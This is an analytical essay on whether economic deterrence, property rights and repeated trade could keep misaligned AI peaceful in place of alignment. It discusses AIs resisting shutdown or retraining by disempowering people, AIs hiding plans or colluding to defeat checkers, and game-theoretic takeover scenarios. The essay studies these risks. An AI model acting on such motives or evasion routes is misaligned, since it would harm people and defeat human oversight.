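# Whether economic deterrence can substitute for alignment as AI capability grows

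## What does it mean to deter an agent by what it stands to lose?

Economic deterrence means keeping an agent from doing harm by ensuring that it would lose more than it gains. The loss can be a fine, a damages award, a forfeited deposit or the end of a profitable business relationship. Courts, regulators, banks and landlords use economic deterrence on people and companies, and some economists and legal scholars think it could work on artificial intelligence too. If AI systems could own property and earn money under the same law as everybody else, they might have so much to lose that they would live peacefully with people, even if their goals were quite unlike human ones. As a legal basis for this, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that corporations already have, including the rights to make contracts and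 hold property.

Critics answer that a threat of loss works only while someone can carry it out, and that no one could carry it out against a sufficiently capable AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) concludes from a game-theoretic model that mutual dependence between people and AI is no substitute for alignment, defined as the degree to which the AI itself cares about the outcomes people care about. Mohseni infers a system's preferences from what it reliably does, which requires no theory of machine minds, and cites studies in which AI systems acted as if they had goals their developers did not intend.

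### Deterrence, alignment and prevention

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, imagines an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of succeeding. If she succeeds, she gets roughly $10 million but has to leave the country and live under another name.

Three things could keep her from stealing the money. She may think stealing is wrong and not want to do it, which is the counterpart of alignment. The payment system may be so secure that she can't get in, which is prevention. Or she may be deterred, meaning that she could get in and would like the money, but values her job, savings and freedom more than a 50% chance at $10 million.

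The border between deterrence and prevention is blurry, but the two are worth separating because they fail in different ways. Prevention fails when someone finds a way around the barrier, while deterrence can fail without any new discovery if the prize grows or the penalty shrinks. Some writers group them together. Carlsmith puts both under "option control" (shaping what an agent can do and what follows if it does), as opposed to "motivation control". Similarly, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats "incentive methods" as one kind of capability control, in the same group as sealing an AI off from the world, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13*.

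Carlsmith also points out that people prevent crime by shaping both options and motives. They make crime difficult and risky, and they teach their children that it is wrong. So the fact that most people obey the law is weak evidence about how an agent without that upbringing would behave.

### Crime as a calculation

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) argues that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders can have ordinary motives and differ from other people only in their costs and benefits. Becker argued that economists could do without the theories of crime of his day, which ranged from skull types and heredity to family upbringing and disenchantment with society. His account carries over easily to AI because nothing in it depends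 on guilt or fear.

Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the offender's utility function. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, so that only averages count, this comes down to Y − pf, the loot minus the average punishment.

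For AI it helps to split the punishment in two. The stake, L, is what the agent forfeits if enforcers catch it, such as a deposit, its property or its legal standing. The value of continued dealings, V, is what it expects to earn by staying within the law and going on trading. (Becker has a version of this too: better lawful income makes crime less attractive.) Write B for the gain from the violation and q for the chance that enforcers both detect and punish it. An agent that complies keeps L and V. An agent that violates gets B and, with probability q, loses L and V. So it complies when

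q(L + V) > B

If an agent has posted a $1 million bond, has no future trade to lose, and faces a 50% chance of detection, its expected loss from a violation is $500,000, so the bond deters violations worth up to that amount. If a more capable agent could gain $2 million and faced only a 20% chance of detection, the bond would have to be $2 million ÷ 0.2, or $10 million. The required bond is ten times larger even though the gain is only four times larger, because the chance of detection also fell.

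| Gain (B) | Detection (q) | Continued dealings (V) | Break-even stake (L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | 0.5 | 0 | $1 million |
| $2 million | 0.5 | 0 | $4 million |
| $2 million | 0.2 | 0 | $10 million |
| $2 million | 0.2 | $4 million | $6 million |
| $2 million | 0.01 | 0 | $200 million |

These figures assume that the violator keeps the gain even when caught. If enforcers can recover it, the required stake is somewhat smaller. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for keeping suppliers honest by making them post deposits, gives both versions. With recovery, the stake has to exceed only (1 − q)/q times the gain. At 50% detection, this lowers the minimum from twice the gain to the gain itself. The $10 million bond above becomes $8 million. The design treats the higher figure as the safe target where the fraud is complete before anyone notices it, and that seems like the right case to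 plan for with a powerful AI.

Carlsmith's employee has to give up her career even if she gets away with the theft, so she loses V for certain rather than with probability q. The condition for deterring violations like that is qL + V > B, which is easier to meet. With a quiet fraud, she would lose V only if somebody found out.

Becker used this arithmetic to show that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously, because police and courts cost money while a larger fine costs society almost nothing. A 5% chance of losing $10 million deters such an offender as well as a 50% chance of losing $1 million. A huge penalty could likewise make up for poor detection when AI systems are hard to monitor, but only until it exceeds everything the offender has to lose. Lawyers call an offender in that position judgment-proof.

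### What capability does to the sum

A more capable agent can usually take more, so B rises. It may also be better at hiding what it did, which would lower q. V could rise or fall, because an agent that is better at its work earns more from honest trade but has less reason to trade if it can produce everything it needs alone.

A change that gives an agent more to lose can also give it more to gain by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent whose reputation brings in business. A better reputation increases the future income the agent would lose by cheating, but it also leads clients to entrust the agent with more money, which it could steal. Suppose an agent handles $1 million a month, charges a 2% fee and could run off with half the money. Theft would bring in $500,000, or 25 months of fees. If the business grows tenfold, the fees and the amount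 it could steal both grow tenfold, but the cost of setting up under a new name stays the same, so only some of the deterrents keep up with the temptation. Cheap new identities make this worse, because an agent that can soon rebuild its business under another name never really loses its future income, V.

People can also seize only what they can reach, such as a stake in an escrow account. They can't seize copies of an AI on computers that no court can find, however much the AI values them. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) includes a version of this limit in its design for a marketplace of AI agents on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Three agents carry out the same task, and two of them have to agree on the result. If each honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing a subtly corrupted result, and they judge independently, three honest agents will catch it 87.5% of the time. If two of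 the three collude, they win the vote and the corrupted result is never caught. Averaging over how likely collusion is, Ruan and Zhang estimate that about 80% of corrupted results would be caught.

Their rules confiscate only a third of the stake, so the deposit needed to protect a $100,000 job is $100,000 ÷ (0.805 × 0.33), or about $376,000. If the three checkers all tend to miss the same things, as copies of one model might, it rises to about $631,000. For attacks that no checker can see, the detection probability q is zero and no stake is large enough. The detection rates are assumptions, so the dollar figures shouldn't carry much weight. But even with detection that is good by the standards of this subject, the design needs a deposit nearly four times the value of the job.

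A large stake costs an agent money whether or not it is honest, because the deposit can't earn a return elsewhere. If that return would be 5% a year, a $10 million bond costs $500,000 annually. Gatta and colleagues note that staking can reduce the effort an honest agent puts into its work. If the bond costs more than the agent earns from lawful trade, the agent is better off not taking part, which economists call a failure of the participation constraint.

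### Whose loss, and who collects

The inequality applies only if the agent itself regards L and V as losses. A forfeited deposit deters an AI only if the money would have served that AI's goals. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that whether models want anything at all is an open question, although some researchers think it is enough if their behaviour changes in response to the offer. The enforcer also has to survive the violation, because a court that the violator has destroyed or taken over can't seize anything. Carlsmith makes the related point that if an AI could take over the world very easily, how much it dislikes failure would stop mattering, because it would hardly expect to fail.

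Deterrence also requires that the agent expect to be better off if it behaves. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that imposing legal duties on AI systems, with punishments attached, would not help on its own. An AI with goals of its own already expects people to switch it off, which would thwart those goals about as completely as any punishment could. In the terms used above, L and V are both zero before anyone passes the law. Property and contract rights are relevant to safety because they give the AI something that enforcers could later take away.

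### AI agents in late 2026

Some of the infrastructure for this already exists. Gatta and colleagues describe x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025 that lets software agents buy data and computing power with digital currency. Developers then proposed two standards for the Ethereum blockchain. ERC-8004, from August 2025, sets up public registries of agents' identities and reputations, and ERC-8183, from February 2026, holds a client's payment in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. None of the three necessarily ties an agent's identity to a verified person or company.

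*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) lists things an agent could put at risk, including prepaid computing time, a public audit record and pay held in escrow, but leaves the detailed mechanism to future work. AgentCity's prototype uses tiny deposits. The stake for a low-risk task is worth about 38 cents, and Ruan and Zhang calculate that it deters only violations worth less than about 10 cents. They describe these settings as illustrations of the mechanism, not as security. In their design, every agent has a responsible human owner, who bears the penalties. This gives owners a useful reason to keep their agents in line, but that is different from deterring an AI that is pursuing its own goals.

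### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who argue about whether deterrence can substitute for alignment often have different claims in mind, and some of those claims need much more evidence than others.

The most modest view is that deterrence only has to last until people find something better. *Making deals with early schemers* is about AIs that conspire against their developers but are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over. Such an AI may have no better option than a deal, whereas one that could take over would probably refuse. How long deterrence lasts depends on how fast the gain (B) and the probability of detection (q) change. Suppose the stake is $10 million, the gain is $1 million and the probability of detection is 50%. If the gain doubles every year and nothing else changes, the stake is enough to deter the AI for about two years and four months. If the probability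 of detection also halves every year, it is enough for about fourteen months.

A stronger claim is that deterrence makes up for imperfect alignment. An AI that cares somewhat about the harm it would do has less to gain from doing it, so a smaller stake is enough to deter it. The agent in the earlier example could gain $2 million with a one-in-five chance of detection, so deterring it required a stake of $10 million. If it minds the harm as much as losing $1.5 million, its net gain is $500,000 and the required stake falls to $2.5 million.

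Risk aversion can help in the same way. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes it as an extra line of defence in case an AI turns out misaligned. An AI that is indifferent to risk and has an even chance of seizing everything will want at least half of everything to stay peaceful. If its utility grows with the square root of its resources, a guaranteed quarter is enough. But someone has to train the AI to be risk-averse, which itself shapes its motives. This version of the claim is plausible, and I think most people on both sides could accept it, but it still requires part of alignment to succeed.

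The disputed claim is that deterrence can permanently replace alignment. This requires q(L + V) to stay above B at every level of capability the AI reaches, without relying on the AI's motives. Salib and Goldstein do not claim this. Mohseni notes that they exclude the most capable systems from their argument, because such an AI might have no use for people and risk nothing by attacking them. The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to the claim. In Mohseni's summary, Hanson holds that a law all parties accept matters most, and that under it people could live on retirement income from what they own, whether or not the AIs share their values.

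## Why does Robin Hanson prefer law to shared values?

Hanson first argued for law over shared values in 2009, after hearing what other people wanted from future robots (his word for AIs of any kind). Most of his law and economics students wanted robots that were weak, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts were willing to accept powerful robots but mostly agreed that it was very important for them to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were missing the point. His argument goes roughly like this:

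1. When people choose a country to live in, or which immigrants to let in, they should care mainly about whether the others are productive and keep the law.
2. If the others get what they want mostly by trading for it, it doesn't matter much what they want.
3. Once robots are far more capable than people, people will be like pensioners who retire abroad. They will have few skills to sell, so they will mainly need the locals to respect their property.
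4. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, that property is safe.

Hanson concluded that people should work hardest at creating and preserving good law, and should tolerate a wide range of values in robots that obey it.

### Choosing neighbours

Hanson asks the reader to imagine having to leave home for another country. Most people would look for a place where they could earn a living, buy things cheaply and not fear robbery. Few would choose a country by how its inhabitants answer surveys about values. He admits some exceptions. You might not want newcomers who crowd your favourite hiking trails. Newcomers who can vote might vote to repeal the laws that let you prosper, and very unhappy ones might revolt.

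This is sensible advice about people, whose values vary within limits. Every immigrant needs food, grows old and can go to prison, and nearly all grew up among people who taught them not to kill. We can therefore learn little from experience with immigrants about a newcomer for whom none of this is true. One reader of the 2009 argument asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, the standard example of an AI with a trivial goal and no reason to stop.

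AI also differs from immigration in that developers have some influence over what an AI wants, while a country picks immigrants from the people who apply. Advice about which immigrants to pick therefore doesn't settle what kind of AI to build.

### Trade or goodwill?

Hanson developed his point about values in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that a powerful AI could be disastrous if it were merely indifferent to some human values. If it valued scientific progress but didn't care whether people existed, for example, people could not expect to survive in the long run.

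Hanson answered that Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond the usual reasons to fear foreigners. People evolved to fear strangers, but trade, contracts and treaties now keep the peace between them. Strangers need only translate each other's language and know what behaviour to expect. People also fear that richer newcomers will outbid them, but different values can reduce this competition. If you want a house by the sea, you are better off if the rich newcomers prefer the mountains. The remaining fears are war and theft, which Hanson thinks people prevent mostly through commitments and monitoring, with little help from empathy.

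The sea-view example doesn't fully answer Chalmers's case, because an AI devoted to science would want energy, land and metal, which people need too. Hanson himself notes that when cars arrived, most horses could no longer earn enough to cover their upkeep. His remedy for people is savings, which horses never had. At 5% interest, $10,000 grows to about $1.3 million in a century. But this remedy depends on secure property rights. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody takes the money, the chance of still having it after a century is only about 37%.

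The researcher Katja Grace objected that trade is second best. If two people each care about their own pleasure, they share a value in a sense that helps neither of them. AI safety researchers want an AI that cares about *your* pleasure. Trading with the world economy is very valuable, but it would be far more so if everyone in it wanted above all to please you. An AI that wanted this would also not need to be deterred, since it would gain nothing by harming you.

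Grace nevertheless agreed with Hanson that law should get more attention, because people can check whether someone follows a rule much more easily than they can check what someone values. It is hard to find out whether a company gives its employees proper toilet breaks, and practically impossible to find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one according to some agreed set of values. Everyone except an AI's programmers would have to take claims about its values on trust.

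This is a good argument for rules, but it depends on broken rules being easier to detect than bad motives, and a capable AI may be able to hide both. Grace also allowed that if one AI were likely to become so intelligent that it controlled everything almost immediately, working on its values would probably be the right approach.

### Retiring among robots

Hanson's argument depends most on the retirement analogy, because it covers the period when people can offer the robots little in return. He expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in that world.

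Most people have no such income, so in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* Hanson suggests a way to provide it by splitting shares in a global index fund into two claims. One pays out if automation suddenly takes most jobs by a certain date, and the other if it doesn't. Workers would buy the first. If investors put the chance at 10%, a claim on $1,000 of the fund would cost around $100.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk of losing it would cost about $300 a year, but that covers only one year of lost wages. A worker would need $600,000 in assets returning 5% to replace the wage indefinitely, which would raise the premium to about $6,000 a year. Returns might be far higher in an economy run by AI, which would lower the premium. But the insurance is worth something only if whoever runs that economy honours the claim.

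Hanson gives two reasons why later generations might respect the property of earlier ones. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he recommends strictly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts so that the practice becomes deeply entrenched. Later generations would then hesitate to break these contracts for fear of unravelling contract law in general, which they would also depend on. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he adds that anyone who starts a revolution to seize property should worry about being the target of the next one. Working adults today could try to kill all the retirees and take their things, but he thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and less out of altruism. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* relies on the same fear of becoming the next victim.

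A shared law protects people for the same reason that a pensioner abroad benefits from courts that the locals need for their own disputes, but the majority can still change the law. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise everyone already alive who needs oxygen, and anyone born later would pay the market price. The commenter also noted that hyperinflation could wipe out people's old savings. None of this requires an AI to break the law, and a ban on oxygen would formally treat humans and AIs equally. Hanson mentioned the danger of hostile voters in 2009 only as an exception, but it looks more like the central case among AIs that can copy themselves easily.

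The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different problem on Econlib (2016), in an exchange about Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. The book describes a society of "ems", computer emulations of human brains that live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That implies about 100 generations a year, so keeping the annual risk below 1% would require each generation's risk to be below about one in 10,000.

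Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two his book covers. He could have objected that Caplan's figure treats the risk as the same in every generation, whereas Hanson hopes that respect for contracts becomes more entrenched with use. If the risk started at 0.5% and halved with each generation, the total would never exceed about 1%. But Hanson gives no strong reason to expect such a steep fall, and fast cultural change could raise the risk instead.

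### One AI or many

All of this assumes that no single AI, or group of AIs acting together, can ignore the law. Hanson thinks the most likely future is "lawful capitalism", in which many organisations supply many AIs and the best AI in each field has competitors that are nearly as good. In the Quillette essay on AI fears, he compares the worst failures in such a world to military coups, or to managers stealing from a firm's owners. These failures would be bad, but they usually wouldn't threaten everyone else.

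In the 2008 debate collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, which people in the field call "foom". Hanson compared this to an imaginary company whose tools make better tools until it can take over the world. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team used its own tools to build better ones, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community.

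He also listed conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices. Leaked information and shared standards would narrow the gap. He accepted that if one competitor might come to dominate all the others, people would have to worry about how "friendly" it was. So Hanson thinks values matter, but less when power is spread out. He concedes again in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) that a single self-improving AI would be less likely to preserve the property rights of "obsolete humans". Even without such an AI, he says, a peaceful retirement is "far from assured" if culture changes as much in a decade as it now does in a thousand years.

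AI has advanced much faster than Hanson forecast. *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (Hanson, 2015) used an informal survey of researchers to suggest that human-level AI would take at least two to four centuries at past rates of progress. His argument could still hold, because it depends more on several AIs staying roughly level with one another than on their arriving slowly. So far, several competing companies have built systems of similar ability, as he expected, but this might not last through a period of very rapid progress.

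### Making the owners pay

Hanson puts the chance of foom at well under 1%, but he has proposed a policy for people who disagree. In *Foom Liability* (2023), he argues that for every AI that takes over the world there would probably be many near misses, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would also take more care to avoid the real thing. They would be liable even if they had been careful, and they would have to carry insurance, since the damage could exceed their wealth. The damages would be

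D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, a great change in the AI's values, and fighting its owners for control.

If H and M are both $10 million and F is 2, the owner owes $20 million with none of the warning signs, $160 million with three, and $5.12 billion with all eight. Yudkowsky said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply, also called *Foom Liability*, suggested requiring the most ambitious AI labs to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Actual law is far from this. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's new law on advanced AI limits financial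 penalties to $1 million.

Hanson's plan penalizes the AI's owners, and the AI may not care about the penalties. An owner facing a $5 billion bill has good reason to check whether the AI is deceiving people or whether its values have changed. In effect, the plan uses economic deterrence to get owners to work harder at alignment and monitoring.

### How much like us?

Hanson also expects AIs to resemble people. In his Quillette essay on AI fears, he writes that developers will design them to "think and act roughly like humans" so that they fit into jobs and roles that people now fill. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* says that AIs are inheriting almost everything they can from human culture.

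Carlsmith thinks this part of the case needs more argument. An AI that developers have trained to fit into the human economy may not have values much like human ones, just as an employee can do a job well without sharing the employer's aims. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives will keep protecting people if AIs hold most of the hard power.

If AIs leave people alone because their values are similar to ours, then shared values are protecting people, which Hanson wanted law to do. He can avoid this problem with the weaker requirement in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, that the two sides be similar enough to use the same institutions. An AI could easily meet that standard, since it can understand a contract without caring about the people who signed it. But then the contract protects people only if the AI has something to lose by breaking it, so Carlsmith's objection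 about who holds power applies again.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay supported Hanson's view by arguing that clever people could presumably defeat everyone else but don't try, because they don't think of themselves as a group and have little in common. AIs might be similarly divided, with alliances that include people on both sides. Hanson recommends encouraging this by having humans and AIs live and work together. Another commenter answered that unless many of the AIs are reliably aligned, the outcome for people could be the same even if the AIs don't unite. Several AI factions fighting over the same land could be as dangerous to the people living there as a single faction.

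### What does "law-abiding" mean?

Hanson's argument depends on robots being "law-abiding enough" to respect human property. This could mean that a robot is disposed to obey the law even when nobody would catch it breaking it, or that it obeys only because the expected penalty outweighs the gain. Both kinds of robot behave alike as long as enforcement works, so you can't tell them apart from a long record of good behaviour. They behave differently only when they find a violation nobody can detect, because penalties can't deter it and only a disposition to obey would prevent it.

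In 2009 Hanson seemed to have in mind something like a disposition to obey the law. He wrote that people coordinate to make sure children are raised to be law-abiding, and contrasted this with wild animals. A reader pointed out that if developers can build robots to value obeying the law, there is no obvious reason not to give them other good values too. Kolt and Caputo (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat designing AI to follow the law as a branch of alignment research, with its own questions about which laws a system should follow and how to test whether it does. Obedience to the law may be an easier target than all of human values, because legislators and courts have already written down much of what the law requires. But a developer who aims for it is still trying to shape the AI's motivations, so it would be one way of aligning AI and could not replace alignment.

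By 2023 Hanson was relying on incentives, claiming that people obey mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval. Such incentives would be a real alternative to alignment, but another of his predictions makes them harder to achieve. He expects AIs to be so easy to copy that competition keeps their wages near subsistence, which for an AI is the cost of running it. An AI that earns only that much has no savings for a court to seize. It could still lose its job, and perhaps its existence, but only the minority of AIs that owned capital would have much property to lose.

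Hanson can't easily rely on AIs being disposed to respect human property either, because he doesn't want people to control what AIs become. *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) argues for letting our artificial descendants choose that for themselves, and *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* says that controlling digital minds to keep them servile and their cultures close to ours looks a lot like slavery. If AIs compete and change freely over many generations, a habit of respecting human property will tend to disappear unless it benefits the AIs that keep it. It benefits them only while someone punishes those that drop it, and once people are too weak to do that, AIs would have to do it for them.

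## Can repeated trade make attack unprofitable?

Hanson's argument depends on someone punishing AIs that take human property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein look for a reason to stay peaceful that would hold even if nobody could punish an attack. They argue that if AIs could make enforceable contracts with people, both sides would earn so much from trade over the years that neither would want to lose it by attacking. They test this with a series of simple games.

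### The game without rights

The games have two players, "humans" and "AIs". The AIs are capable, at least partly misaligned, and legally owned by the companies that made them. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the police and courts will side with the company if the AI resists. Shutdown or retraining would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to disempower people first, including people outside the company, who would probably help the company.

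Each player can attack the other or ignore it. An attack means trying to put the other side out of action for good, because a limited attack would invite retaliation. The payoffs are:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AIs attack** | 1000 each | AIs 5000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5000 | 3000 each |

If people ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring people. If people attack, the AIs get 1000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. So the AIs do better by attacking whatever people do, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1000 each, although they would each get 3000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome where neither side could do better by changing only its own move.

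Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters. They assume that war is destructive and that attacking is much better than being attacked. If war destroyed so much that even a one-sided attack was worth only 2900 to the attacker, mutual restraint would already be an equilibrium, and people could reach it without giving AIs new rights. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape.

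They first consider giving AIs only basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. People could still make the AIs work for them, but would have to treat them somewhat better. In the new game, an AI that obeys gets 1500 and people get 3500. The AI would get only 1000 from a war, so it obeys.

Salib and Goldstein change one number to show that this peace is fragile. People have to give the AI more than 1000, or it will fight. They also have to keep more than 3000 for themselves, or they would rather leave the AI alone, in which case it does best by attacking. Both conditions can be met when a one-sided attack is worth 5000, but not when it is worth 3999. An AI would also have reason to doubt that the protections would last, because people lose whatever the protections give the AI.

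### What contracts can and can't enforce

Trade doesn't have this problem, since it can make both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's trading game, a buyer and a seller each start with 1. If the buyer values the goods at 6 and pays 3 for them, both end up with 3. But if one side hands over its part first, the other can keep both the goods and the money, which gives the cheat 5 and the victim nothing. Because both sides expect this, they don't trade, and both stay at 1.

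An enforceable contract changes the payoffs because the victim can sue. If one side cheats, each side gets 2 after damages and legal costs. That is less than the 3 from an honest deal, so both sides keep their word.

Salib and Goldstein reject a contract in which people and AIs promise not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in, and possibly nobody to bring the case. But if an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time and people then refuse to provide it, the courts are still there to order them to.

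For such deals to work, Salib and Goldstein think AIs need three kinds of rights. They need the right to make contracts and the right to own property, or their owners could take whatever they earned. They also need the right to bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm), or people could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein oppose rights to self-improvement, unlimited copying and privacy, because these could let an AI become much stronger quickly or without anyone noticing. They take no firm position on the right to vote.

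Daniel Filan, in the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, asked whether reputation could serve the same purpose. A business that cheats its customers soon loses them, even if nobody sues. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but he thought it worked best in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. He also pointed out that an AI's owner can currently empty its digital wallet at any time, because the law treats the money as the owner's.

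Courts deter cheating in trade, but they cannot punish a successful attack or enforce a promise not to attack. The AI is restrained instead by the value of the trade it would lose, V. It would certainly lose all of V, whether or not anyone detected the attack.

### How many rounds are enough?

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 from an honest round of trade, while a surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has gained 5,001 from trade. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides will do better by staying peaceful if they can trade for longer than this.

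In the model, an attacker's total is 5000 whenever it strikes, even if it had already earned more than that from trade. A real attacker would probably keep its earlier earnings, so only future trade could deter it. The AI would always need to expect at least 1,667 more rounds, however many it had already played. Salib and Goldstein's appendix has a shorter game that illustrates the problem, in which trade yields 4 a round for three rounds and a surprise attack yields 10. Three rounds of trade yield 12, which is more than an attack in the first round. But an AI that traded for two rounds and kept the 8 it earned could attack in the third and finish with 18.

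Another simplification makes peace look less attractive than it should. In the first game, each side got 3000 from being left alone, but Salib and Goldstein leave out this payoff when they add trade. If peaceful traders get the 3000 as well, trade only has to add 2000 to beat an attack, which takes 667 rounds.

Salib and Goldstein also ignore discounting, saying that it would generally just mean more rounds. But if discounting is heavy enough, no number of rounds will suffice. The discount factor, β, is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to this one, including the chance that there is a next round. Endless trade at 3 a round is worth 3/(1 − β) today, which exceeds 5000 only if β is above 0.9994. If β is 0.999, endless trade is worth 3000, and the AI does better by attacking.

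How demanding this is depends on the length of a round. Salib described the two sides to Filan as waking up each day and deciding whether to trade or fight. With daily rounds, the requirements are:

| Value of attack | Value of one day's trade | Lowest β per day | Largest yearly discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5000 | 3 | 0.9994 | about 20% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 0.99994 | about 2% |
| 50,000 | 30 | 0.9994 | about 20% |

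A limit of 20% a year is fairly generous. The AI would still prefer to trade if it thought there was a 10% chance each year that people would end the arrangement. But if the gains from attacking grow tenfold and the gains from trade don't, even a 3% annual chance would make it prefer to attack. If both grow tenfold, the limit stays at 20%. So a more capable AI isn't necessarily more dangerous in this model, but it becomes more dangerous if its gains from attacking grow faster than its gains from trade.

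Repeated trade also can't prevent an attack if both sides know when trade will stop being worthwhile. Suppose everyone expects the AIs to attack in ten years, when they will no longer need people. People would want to attack in year nine, so the AIs would want to attack in year eight, and so on back to the present. Salib accepted this, telling Filan that with a predictable date for war, "you do backwards induction to today and you start the war now".

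Both sides therefore have to believe that trade could continue indefinitely. Salib said this requires that it not be obvious that people will run out of useful work, and Filan asked whether researchers should avoid studying the question. Salib thought knowing more would probably help on balance, because people could use law to steer towards a future where trade continues. But a capable AI may find the answer before people do, and it might not tell them.

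### Trust

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. An AI that expects people to attack still gets 1000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein call this kind of game a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they work together. A hunter who expects the others to leave does better by chasing a hare alone.

How much the AI needs to trust people depends on how valuable trade is. If the total value of peaceful trade is X and the AI thinks people will stay peaceful with probability p, it expects pX from trading and 5000p + 1000(1 − p) from attacking. Trading is better only if p is greater than 1000/(X − 4000).

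| Value of peaceful trade (X) | Rounds needed, without discounting | Minimum confidence that people will stay peaceful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5001 | 1,667 | 99.9% |
| 6000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,002 | 3,334 | 17% |

At 1,667 rounds, then, the AI would have to be almost certain that people wouldn't attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is both safer and more profitable. If "safer" means better for someone who thinks the other side is equally likely to trade or attack, trade is safer only when X is above 6000. In their three-round example, trading and attacking both have an average payoff of 6 against such an opponent, so trading is no safer than attacking.

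They think law could help supply the missing trust by acting as a focal point, an arrangement that each side follows because it expects the other to. They recommend giving AIs rights early, while the AIs are too weak to threaten anyone. People could keep everything a weak AI produces, so giving up a share to the AI would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate.

AIs would learn something about people's intentions from this, but people would learn much less about the AIs' intentions, because a weak AI has good reason to trade peacefully whatever it plans to do later. Salib and Goldstein also say that granting rights early would be fairly safe because people could override them after a frightening incident. That may well be true, but the possibility of an override gives the AI another reason to worry that the arrangement won't last.

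A commenter on *Beyond Control*, an online essay in favour of AI rights, raised the similar problem that if AIs became very rich, people would have a huge incentive to pass a law confiscating their wealth. Salib and Goldstein answer that governments could also tax foreign companies into ruin, but few do because they would lose the benefits of trade. People therefore face the same choice between trade and plunder as the AI does, and the incentive to trade protects the AI as long as its future business is worth more to them than the wealth they could seize today.

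### Will people have anything to sell?

The argument from repeated trade assumes that AIs will keep wanting something from people. AIs might buy land or computers, but once they had all they wanted, people would mostly have their work to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become better than people at every job, but they think people could still find work because of comparative advantage.

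In one example, a lawyer named Alice charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of paid work. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice saves $200 by hiring Betty, even though Alice is faster. If Alice could charge $10,000 an hour, hiring Betty would save her $4,700. Similarly, a more capable AI might gain more from hiring people, because its time would be more valuable.

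Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it never runs out of work. It is better than people at maintaining its servers, but any chip it uses to control a repair robot can't be used to look for primes. It might therefore give people something in return for looking after the servers, perhaps the formula for a vaccine that takes it little computing power to invent.

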